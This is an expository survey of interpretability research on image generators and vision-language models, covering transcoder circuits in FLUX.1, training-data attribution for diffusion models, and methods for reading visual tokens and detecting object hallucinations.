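An autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity but doesn't show how the next layer uses it. A transcoder replaces a layer with a sparse version that computes the layer's output from its input. Researchers can then trace links from features in one layer to features in the next, and look for a circuit, a set of connected features that together produce a behaviour.

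In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues did this in a fast version of FLUX.1 that generates images in four steps. The first 19 blocks of FLUX.1 process image patches and prompt tokens in separate streams, which exchange information only through attention. They trained 32 transcoders to replace the feed-forward networks of both streams in the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder had 49,152 possible features and received the denoising step as an input. Leaving out the step roughly doubled the error for text in one layer but made little difference for images, which fits the small gain in *TIDE*.

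To trace what activates a target feature, they calculate the contribution of every earlier feature $i$. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

$$A_i = z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activity, $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the network's activity, and $g$ measures how the target's input responds to changes in that activity. If $z_i$ is 2 and $g \cdot d_i$ is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. A negative contribution means that the feature holds the target down. Repeating the calculation for the most important sources, up to 1,000 times, produces a graph in about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

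The contributions add up exactly only because the method holds the attention weights fixed. A graph can therefore show that information about "cat" reached an image patch, but not why the patch attended to that word. Each graph also explains only one feature at one denoising step, so the team compares graphs from different steps to follow a process over time.

The transcoders were less accurate for images than for text. On a scale where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than always predicting the average, their error was 0.001 to 0.011 for text and 0.04 to 0.30 for images. With all 32 transcoders in place, generated images kept their layout and main objects but differed in fine details. Before conversion to pixels, their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.78. In the simplified graphs, other features accounted for 84% of the input to text features but only 46% of the input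 to image features, where errors accounted for another 30%. Claims about links within the image stream are therefore less certain than those about links within the text stream.

### Testing the candidate circuits

In graphs for 20 image features, the text stream supplied 89.9% of the contributions at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Changing text features should therefore work only early on. The team tested this and other predictions by multiplying feature activities by a constant. People then labeled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

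| Intervention | Outcome | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress "cat" text features in the first two steps | The cat disappears | 72.2% | In the last two steps: 0% |
| Suppress features for related words such as "batter" and "glove" | A baseball bat keeps its shape but becomes a plain stick | 87.5% | Suppressing "baseball bat" features: 27.1% |
| Suppress "dog" features and a feature that holds "cat" down | The dog becomes a cat | 36.1% | Suppressing "dog" features alone: 2.8% |
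| Raise "right" and lower "left" | The red object moves to the right half | 85% | Lowering "left" alone: 39% |
| Raise features for emptiness, given a prompt for a room without a cat | No cat appears | 12.5% | No intervention: 8.75% |

The baseball result is the best argument for tracing links, because the context features are inactive on the words "baseball bat" and a search for features active on those words would miss them. The dog-to-cat comparison is harder to interpret, because the combined intervention also suppressed the dog features less strongly. In the empty room failure, the model had text features for emptiness, but they had little effect on the picture. Suppressing the "cat" text features removed the cat every time.

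Another experiment addressed objects that the model tends to draw in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for a different one. Given "a white stop sign", it usually drew a red one. In the graph, text features linking stop signs with red outweighed those for white. Over eight prompts of this kind, the requested colour appeared in 36.2% of images without intervention, 56.2% when the team suppressed one "red" image feature, and 82.1% when they also suppressed three text features from the graph.

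A simpler method, which chose the three extra features by how often they were active together with the "red" feature, scored 76.7%. The difference from the graph's 82.1% was not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that it destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%, though it still destroyed the blue strawberry in all 30 attempts. On two other models, the graph was more clearly ahead at producing the requested colour, but a language model that accepts images did all the judging in those tests.

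Mazur and colleagues found these cases by inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They kept a case if it suggested a testable idea, whether or not the test succeeded. This guards against reporting only successes, but the cases are not a representative sample of what the model does.

### Strong steering and who judges the picture

The colour experiment multiplied a transcoder feature's activity by −80, but this activity is never negative in normal use. An effect at that strength shows that the feature can influence the picture, but it may be weak evidence of what the feature normally does.

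The experiment with "left" and "right" shows that the useful range of strengths can be narrow. The 85% success rate came from multiplying the two features by −10 and 10. At a strength of 3, the composition almost never changed, and at 30, the image was unrecognisable in 59 of 80 cases. Testing only the highest strength would therefore show a dramatic effect but reveal nothing about position.

Suppressing unrelated features as a control helps to distinguish a specific effect from general damage. When the team suppressed a feature for reflections, the reflection often blurred or disappeared. When they equally suppressed two features from the same layer that were only weakly linked to the target, all 85 images stayed unchanged.

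Even when the image is intact, a person or a model has to judge what it shows. In 2023, Basu and colleagues relied mainly on CLIP scores, with a threshold set using human ratings. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is also a CLIP model, so CLIP scoring and Stable Diffusion may share some errors. Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash both to describe features and to check the descriptions, and they warn that it may respond to simple properties such as colour.

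To measure how much their results depended on the judge, Mazur and colleagues had Qwen3.6, a language model that accepts images, label the same images that people had labelled. The direction of every comparison stayed the same, but some rates changed a great deal. People judged that suppressing the context features had turned the baseball bat into a plain stick in 87.5% of images. With Qwen3.6 the figure was 37.5%, and it still labelled many of the sticks as baseball bats.

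## Tracing generated images to their training data, from 2023

Training-data attribution scores each training image by how much a generated image depends on it, much as an attribution map scores each region of an input. It complements attention maps and circuits, which explain a generated image by what happens inside the trained model. The scores could help to pay artists whose work a model relies on, or to find the training images behind an unwanted output.

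### Influence, similarity and copying

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, define a set of training images as influential for a generated picture if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer produce that picture. One can test this because separately trained diffusion models tend to turn the same starting noise into similar images, as Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) report in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. If the retrained model produces quite a different image from the same noise and prompt, the removed images were influential.

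A training image can look very similar to a generated image yet have little influence on it. Suppose the training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of a lighthouse. Removing one would change little because nine remain, so each has almost no influence on its own. Removing all ten might stop the model from drawing that lighthouse.

Memorisation means that the model reproduces a training image almost exactly. Georgiev and colleagues treat it as a special case of attribution, in which a few nearly identical training images account for the result. They cite researchers who extracted training images from diffusion models, and the developers of the image generator DALL·E 2, who greatly reduced memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. A near-copy is good evidence of a picture's source, but most generated pictures are not that close to any training image.

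Measuring influence exactly would take far too much computation. Wang and colleagues used a version of COCO with 118,287 training images, so removing them one at a time would require retraining the model 118,287 times. Testing every set of 500 images would require vastly more retraining.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions estimate how removing training image $j$ would change a target $m$, which measures how the model handles the generated picture. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, use the approximation

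$$m(\theta_{-j}) - m(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ holds the model's weights, $\theta_{-j}$ the weights after retraining without image $j$, $N$ is the number of training images and $\ell_j$ is the training loss on image $j$. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying its inverse by $\nabla \ell_j$ estimates how the weights would shift, and $\nabla m$ converts that shift into a change in the target.

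For example, a model with one weight can learn the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimising half the squared distance to each. The learned weight is 3 and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will shift the weight by (3 − 6)/4 = −0.75, to 2.25. The average of the remaining numbers is 2, so the predicted shift is in the right direction but too small.

Even a small diffusion model with 35.7 million weights would need an $H$ with more than $10^{15}$ entries. TRAK, originally designed for classifiers, therefore compresses each gradient with a random projection and builds a much smaller matrix from the results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead approximate $H$ layer by layer. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) points out a more basic weakness in the formula, which assumes a strictly convex loss. Such a loss has at most one minimum, but the loss of a neural network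 can have many.

### Which number to explain, and at which step

The natural target is the probability that the model generates the picture, but this is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Most methods use the denoising loss instead. They add noise $w$ to the picture and measure how badly the network predicts it:

$$\ell(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,w}\,\big\|w - \hat w_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

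Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture and $\hat w_\theta$ is the predicted noise. Averaging over $t$ gives one score per training image for the whole process.

Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK to score training images separately for each denoising step. At a chosen step, they take the model's current estimate of the finished picture, add the amount of noise for that step, and use the loss as the target. In one example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, drew a horse. The chance that the finished picture would show a horse rose sharply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. The training images with the strongest positive influence on the result began to include horses at around step 575.

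After step 500, horses also appeared among the images that most opposed the result. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the model could no longer avoid drawing a horse by then, so these images pushed it towards a different kind of horse, such as one of another colour. A single score for the whole process would not show this change.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the choice of target can have unexpected effects. They tried to predict changes in a measure that approximates a generated picture's probability more closely than the ordinary loss does, but their formula predicted those changes better when they applied it to the loss. The formula also predicted that removing some groups of training images would lower the loss on a generated picture, but removing them mostly raised it.

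### Making the model forget the picture

Wang and colleagues reversed the procedure. Instead of removing training images and checking the generated picture, they make the model unlearn the picture and check which training images it now handles worse. The score of training image $z$ is

$$\tau(z) = \ell(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}, z) - \ell(\theta, z)$$

This takes one round of unlearning per picture, followed by a pass through the training set. Raising the loss on the picture would damage the model's ability to generate other images, so the method also penalises changes to weights that matter for those images. Without this penalty, the training images it picked were no more influential than random ones.

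The reversal assumes that two images influence each other about equally. This is true of the influence-function formula when the target is the loss, because swapping the two images leaves the result unchanged, but it may not be true of actual retraining.

### Predicting models trained on half the data

The linear datamodeling score tests whether attribution scores predict what retraining does:

1. Train models on many random subsets of the training images, usually half of them each.
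2. For each model, measure the target for the generated picture.
3. Predict that value by adding up the attribution scores of the images in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values.

Suppose that four subsets have predicted ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and actual ranks of 1, 3, 2 and 4. The rank differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. The score is

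$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

Georgiev and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets to average out the randomness of training. This takes a lot of compute, but researchers can reuse the same models to test any number of methods and pictures.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) used this score to compare targets in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. Their method, D-TRAK, replaces the loss in TRAK's gradients with $\|\hat w_\theta\|^2$, the squared size of the predicted noise. Surprisingly, this target predicted changes in the actual loss better than the loss itself did, even though it ignores whether the predicted noise is correct. The table gives scores for generated images, in percent. CIFAR-2 contains two of CIFAR-10's classes, and the ArtBench sets contain paintings in two or five styles.

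| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| TRAK | 15.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | 25.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 23.9 |

Zheng and colleagues had no theoretical justification for D-TRAK. They suggest that its gradients retain more information about how the weights affect the network's output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that the change was tuned to the benchmark, and report that their own method, using the ordinary loss as its target, beat D-TRAK.

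All the correlations in the table are low. Adding up scores also assumes that images contribute separately, which fails for the ten lighthouse photographs.

### Removing the images and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the highest-scoring images, retrain the model and generate the picture again. Wang and colleagues did this for 110 pictures from a model trained on COCO. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a better approximation for the unlearning step and a fast method trained to imitate the resulting rankings. The fast method turns each image and its caption into a vector, so it can find influential images with a similarity search. The results below are for removing 4,000 images, about 3.4% of the training set.

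| Method | Time per picture | Rise in loss, × 1,000 (higher is better) | Change in pixels, × 100 (higher is better) | CLIP similarity to the original (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | – | 3.47 | 4.05 | 0.785 |
| DINO similarity | 11.6 ms | 8.06 | 5.88 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 3.76 min | 7.05 | 4.75 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 9.59 | 7.82 | 0.644 |
| Unlearning, 2024 | 2.28 h | 9.78 | 6.07 | 0.636 |
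| Unlearning, 2025 | 2.28 h | 10.70 | 7.54 | 0.580 |
| Fast method | 18.7 ms | 9.35 | 6.27 | 0.605 |

The random row is nearly the same for 500 removed images as for 4,000, so it probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs. DINO similarity beat TRAK on all three measures, although it uses no information about the generator. Visual similarity is therefore a useful clue to influence, though the two are not the same. The fast method does slightly better than DINO.

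Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, report better results with another form of unlearning (MUCS). It continues training the model on the original data while raising the loss on the generated picture, and stops when that loss nears that of an untrained network. It then compares the original and unlearned models' losses on each training image, using the same noise for both.

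They removed 2% of the training data for each of 20 pictures, up to 40% in total, and retrained. The score below is roughly the chance that a picture changed more after this removal than after a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DAS, from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), adapts gradient-based attribution more closely to diffusion models.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | COCO |
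|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Unlearning, 2024 | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

Wang and colleagues' unlearning method did little better than chance here, which conflicts with the results they reported. Serrà and colleagues tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10 and used a different kind of model, so the test may have put it at a disadvantage. Noise may also matter, since the score of MUCS on COCO fell by 19% when Serrà and colleagues measured the losses with different noise each time, as earlier unlearning methods do.

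Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, use gradients to estimate the squared difference between the original and retrained models' predictions, instead of the change in loss. They argue that a change in loss does not necessarily mean a change in output. The output can also change without changing the loss. If the true noise is 0 and the prediction moves from 1 to −1, the squared error stays at 1. They report beating the best unlearning method on two of the same three datasets. A faster version, which uses the diffusion model's internal activity, keeps most of the accuracy and takes milliseconds.

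### How far the evidence reaches

Retraining tests are feasible only for fairly small models and datasets. The pictures in Serrà and colleagues' tests were at most 64 by 64 pixels. Zheng and colleagues trained models with 35.7 million and 118.8 million weights from scratch. For Stable Diffusion, they trained only 25.5 million added weights, so their scores trace pictures to the paintings used for fine-tuning, not to the original training data.

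Wang and colleagues also applied their fast method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with captions. In this test, they could only check whether it ranked 100,000 candidate training images for each generated picture in the same way as the slow unlearning method. Even if the rankings agree, both methods could be wrong about which training images influenced the picture.

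A benchmark that Wang, Efros and colleagues introduced in 2023 avoids the need for retraining. They fine-tuned a large model on one or a few known images, so those images must have influenced what it then generated. An attribution method has to find the known images among many unrelated ones. In a later test with 100,000 other images, unlearning matched image-similarity methods tuned for this benchmark when the known images showed an object, and clearly beat those methods when the images showed an artist's style. But fine-tuning gives a few images far more influence than an ordinary training image has, so a method that succeeds on this benchmark may not succeed at tracing ordinary training images.

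An ordinary training image may have very little influence on a generated one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with enough training data, the probability of a generated image stayed almost the same whichever random half of the data they removed. For such an image, a ranking of training images may be a poor guide to how much any of them mattered.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, object to using one score for everything in a picture, because one training image may contribute the subject and another the style. Their method compares the model's internal activity with and without a given property at several denoising steps. They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then asked it for red triangles. When they traced the shape, 92% of the ten highest-ranked training images were triangles, compared with 34% for TRAK. This shows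 that the method can separate shape from colour, but this test doesn't measure whether removing those images from the training data would change the picture.

### Pictures assembled from patches

The mathematics of diffusion suggests that these models should only be able to copy. For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the best possible estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image $x_t$ is a weighted average of the training images:

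$$\hat x_0 = \sum_i p_i\, x_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

As the noise disappears, the weight of the closest training image approaches 1, and a perfectly trained model would output that image.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why real models produce new images rather than copies of their training images. Because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, it can at best compare each small patch with training patches, including those from other positions. Different parts of the picture can then end up matching different training images. If the training set contained one white image and one black image, a perfect model could only generate one or the other, but a model limited to comparing small patches could generate a picture that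 is white on one side and black on the other.

The theory predicts the actual images that trained networks produce, after adjusting one setting that varies with the denoising step. Its best version had a median $r^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95 on CIFAR-10, 0.94 on both MNIST and the clothing images of FashionMNIST, and 0.96 on the faces of CelebA. These figures are for small networks made only of convolutions. Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture, and take text prompts, so the theory may not hold for them. A high $r^2$ could also reflect the overall layout of light and dark more than fine detail.

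If a picture is a mosaic of patches, it makes sense to trace its parts separately. Wang and colleagues did this for a picture of a motorcycle and a stop sign by unlearning one object at a time, and found different training images for each. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) does not use the model at all. It scores training images by how closely their patches match those of the generated picture, at several scales, and reports results close to those of gradient-based methods. This makes attribution possible for models whose weights are secret. But the scores are the same for every model trained on the same images, so they cannot show that one model memorised a photograph and another did not.

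## Reading image information inside models that write text, from 2023

Vision-language models such as LLaVA write captions and answer questions about images. The model converts an image into a few hundred vectors, which precede the words of the user's question. A word's vector stands for a known word, but nothing in training specifies what the vector for a piece of an image should mean, so researchers have to infer what it contains.

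### How an image enters a language model

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns each image patch into a vector. An adapter, also called a projector or connector, converts these vectors to the size the language model accepts. Researchers call the converted vectors visual tokens. The language model processes them together with the word vectors and writes its answer one token at a time.

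Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA 1.5, which cuts an image into 576 patches and has one visual token for each. Its language model holds more than 95% of the parameters. As in CLIP's vision transformer, each layer of the language model adds to a token's vector, written $h^l$ after layer $l$, but here a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the visual tokens therefore do not depend on the question, because the image comes before it.

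Training rewards the model for predicting the next word of the answer. A visual token has no correct word to match, so its vector can take any form that helps the model predict the later words correctly.

### Neurons that turn image content into words

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) examined a model that connected BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. The linear adapter between them was the only part trained on captioned images.

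If the adapter translated images into words, the visual tokens should lie close to the vectors of words that fit the image. To test this, the team took the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each visual token and used CLIP to score how well they matched the image. These vocabulary tokens scored 19.17, about the same as random vectors (19.22) and well below the model's own captions (23.62). The translation therefore seemed to happen inside the language model.

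To find the neurons responsible, the team multiplied each neuron's activity by the gradient of the score for the caption's first noun. A neuron adds a fixed direction to a token's vector, and the model's output matrix shows which words that direction promotes. One neuron in layer 14 was active on images of horses and promoted "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the high-scoring neurons mostly promoted recognisable English words, and those words matched the images almost as well as the captions did.

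Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Some of this difference is expected, because the score used to select the neurons estimates the effect of ablation. Still, the result confirms that the captions depend on a small share of the neurons.

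### Removing the tokens that cover an object

Neo and colleagues tested where LLaVA keeps the information about an object. They replaced some of the visual tokens with an average visual token, then asked the model to describe the image, say whether the object was there, or answer a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
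|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Highest-ranked by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

The information is mostly in the tokens at the object's location, with some in adjacent tokens. The last row tests whether the model instead relies on a few background tokens that seem to summarise the whole image.

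The team had kept only images in which LLaVA missed the object after they covered it with noise, so the answers had to depend on the object's pixels. The encoder could still have moved that information to other tokens, but the experiment shows that it mostly did not. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three models. Removing object tokens hurt their ability to locate the object even more than their ability to name it.

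### The logit lens

A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the last layer's vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020, applies the same matrix to earlier layers:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h^{l}\big)$$

Suppose a visual token has the vector (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only two words, "dog" with the row (1, 0) and "grass" with the row (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so the lens gives "dog" a probability of 0.73.

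In LLaVA, visual tokens become easier to read in later layers. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, patches of a plate gave nothing meaningful in the early layers but gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. Neo and colleagues found "diam" and "cross" on a sweater with a diamond pattern. They also measured what share of an object's tokens gave its exact class name. At the best layer for each image, this share averaged 23.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and 6.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model with a different adapter.

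These low figures may partly reflect a weakness of the logit lens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that late-layer patches often decode to commas and articles, but that removing a direction common to text makes words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appear. The lens also relies on the output matrix, which the model uses to predict the next word, and that word may not describe the current patch. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch showing the written word "couch", which the logit lens decoded as "potato", as in "couch potato".

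A word read from an image token may also have no effect on the model's answer. For a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues read numbers, possibly a count of the apples, from background tokens, but ablating those tokens did not change the model's description.

### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, compares visual tokens with words as the language model represents them within a sentence:

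1. Run about 3 million image captions through the language model and store the vectors of their words at eight layers.
2. Take a visual token's vector from any layer and find the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Return the matching words with their captions, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

The team tested 15 models. They built nine of them by combining three language models with three image encoders and training only the adapter. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the patch directly, as a related idea or as something elsewhere in the image. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of humans. Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for EmbeddingLens, which uses the language model's input word vectors.

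The criterion is lenient, but it is the same for all three methods. LatentLens takes its candidate words from image captions, whereas the older lenses draw on a whole vocabulary full of punctuation and word fragments, so some of the improvement may come from better candidates. A random 1% of the stored vectors worked nearly as well as the full set in three of the models, with 67.3% of tokens interpretable compared with 71.6%.

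The two largest models from the LLaVA and Qwen families at first scored 33 to 35%. In a November 2026 update, the team traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were closest to most visual tokens whatever the image showed. After they rescaled each dimension, 50 to 80% of tokens were interpretable at every layer.

LatentLens also shows which layer the closest words come from. Visual tokens that had just entered the language model were usually most similar to words from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. This may help explain why a small adapter is enough to connect the two models, since the adapter can produce vectors like those the language model computes after reading some context, rather than having to imitate individual words. However, a hub from layer 16 would also make many visual tokens seem to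 match that layer, so the comparison is worth repeating with the rescaled vectors.

The leap seems to contradict Schwettmann and colleagues, who found no meaning in the tokens that entered GPT-J, but they compared those tokens only with input word vectors. In Krojer and colleagues' models, that comparison worked for 34 to 62% of tokens in those built on OLMo and for fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The tokens entering GPT-J may also have had a meaning that the comparison missed. If so, the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues found convert this meaning into output words rather than create it.

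### Reusing features learned from text

Researchers have already trained and labelled sparse autoencoders for several language models, using only text. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features in these autoencoders could also describe images. In ordinary Gemma-based models, the autoencoders reconstructed visual tokens well only in the last layers, as *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) had found. In a model based on LLaMA 3.1, the autoencoders did not reconstruct visual tokens well at any layer.

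Their method, VISTA, therefore trains the adapter to produce visual tokens that the text autoencoder can reconstruct. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l\big\|_2^2$$

Here $e^l$ is the visual tokens' activity at layer $l$, $\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies. With DINOv2 as the encoder and a small Gemma model, the constraint roughly tripled the share of layers where at least one of the three strongest features matched the image. Accuracy on standard benchmarks fell slightly for the Gemma model but mostly rose for LLaMA.

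To test whether the features affect the answer, the team edited the tokens covering an object in 100 images. They subtracted a feature's direction to remove the object, or added another feature's direction to replace it. A language model gave an edit 2 points if the description changed as intended with no invented details, 1 if it changed but included invented details, and 0 if the edit failed.

| Method | Average for removal | Average for replacement |
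|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same model without the added constraint | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Best autoencoder trained on the image encoder | 1.06 | 0.99 |

The edits show that text features can control what the retrained model writes about an image. They do not show that ordinary models use those features, and the second row suggests that such models often do not. Removing objects also had side effects. After the team edited out a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

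The result for LLaMA seems to conflict with LatentLens, which found most visual tokens interpretable in its Llama 3 models, but the two tests measure different things. Cosine similarity requires only a rough match in direction, whereas an autoencoder has to reproduce the whole vector. A visual token can therefore resemble the word "dog" and still contain much information that text features cannot express.

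The studies also differ on how well CLIP preserves location. With the small Gemma model, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's box in 20.1% of cases for CLIP and 92.7% for DINOv2. But Neo and colleagues found that object information in LLaVA, which uses CLIP, stays near the object. Part of the difference may come from the language model, since Kravets and colleagues found that CLIP did better with larger language models. The single strongest token may also not show where most of the information lies.

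### Position and colour

Some properties of a patch, such as its place in the image, have no obvious word. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, looked for such properties with independent component analysis, which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. They applied it to the visual tokens of 740 COCO images at each layer of three models and inspected the 100 tokens with the highest value on each direction.

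A direction counted as object-selective if most of these tokens showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if the tokens came from nearly the same place in their images. Object-selective directions were common in the early layers of all three models, which fits LatentLens better than the logit lens. They became rarer in the middle layers, then more common again in LLaVA and Gemma but not in Qwen3-VL. Position-selective directions became much more common in Qwen3-VL's later layers. The evidence for colour consists only of examples, such as directions for black regions.

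When object-selective directions become less common, the model may still hold the information, spread over several directions. Kitano and colleagues also did not test whether changing a direction changes the model's answer, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work.

### Detecting objects that are not in the image

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that are not in the image, an error known as object hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to detect such objects. Their score for an object, its internal confidence, is the highest probability the lens gives its name at any visual token $i$ and any layer $l$:

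$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h_i^{l}\big)_o$$

Real objects tended to score higher than hallucinated ones. Using this score instead of the word's probability in the model's output raised average precision by 22% for LLaVA and 47% for InstructBLIP, another vision-language model.

To remove a suspected hallucination, they subtracted the direction $t$ of the object's name from every visual token $k$ that pointed partly along it:

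$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

With $k = (3, 1)$, $t = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the result is (0, 1), which has no component left in the object's direction. The value used for LLaVA was $\alpha = 3.5$, which in this example gives (−7.5, 1) and pushes the token away from the object.

Across 500 images, the edit reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 583 to 444 for LLaVA and from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP, about a quarter in each case. With OPERA, an earlier method that changes how the model chooses words, the counts were 462 and 472, respectively.

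Applied to one object at a time, the edit removed 86.0% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects but only 6.9% of the real ones, so the method is fairly safe when the detector mistakes a real object for a hallucination. The result also suggests that the direction of an object's name carries only part of LLaVA's information about a real object.

### Newer tests against hallucinations

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that LLaVA's later layers attend to the image about as much when the model names a hallucinated object as when it names a real one. They therefore apply the logit lens to the three patches that receive the most attention and check whether any of them decodes to a word similar to the object's name. On 500 images, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for internal confidence.

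They then masked those patches and had the model caption the image again. About two-thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, such as a bowl that the model had apparently mistaken a blurry round area for. The rest stayed, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one, and the team attributes these to the model associating objects that usually appear together. Some objects may have disappeared only because masking any part of an image can change the caption.

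The method also gives more weight to the words decoded from the image for the objects that stayed. Together, the two steps lowered the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.8% to 26.8%. For Qwen2-VL, a newer model, the share fell from 31.4% to 24.0%, barely better than the 24.7% achieved by an older method that amplifies attention to the image.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven detectors with a rule that ignores the image and treats objects as more suspect the later they appear in the caption. The score below is the percent chance that a hallucinated object ranks as more suspect than a real one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

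| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 72.4 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| Internal confidence | 78.6 | 69.1 | 76.2 |
| Attention to the image | 81.1 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Attention to earlier caption words | 84.0 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
| Position in the caption | 83.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |

Position alone performed better than internal confidence on average, but internal confidence does depend on the image. When the team gave a larger LLaVA model a blank image with the original caption, the performance of internal confidence fell to chance or below, while the two attention scores performed nearly as well as before. Those scores had mostly reflected position, which may explain how the amount of attention can seem to reveal hallucinations even though Wang and colleagues found no such difference in LLaVA's later layers.

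Internal confidence also added information when the team combined it with position and four other detectors. When they asked the larger LLaVA model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the caption. Both attention scores then fell to near chance and performed worse than internal confidence. Chen and colleagues did not test Wang and colleagues' patch-decoding check, so it is unclear how much of that check's advantage would remain with this kind of prompt.

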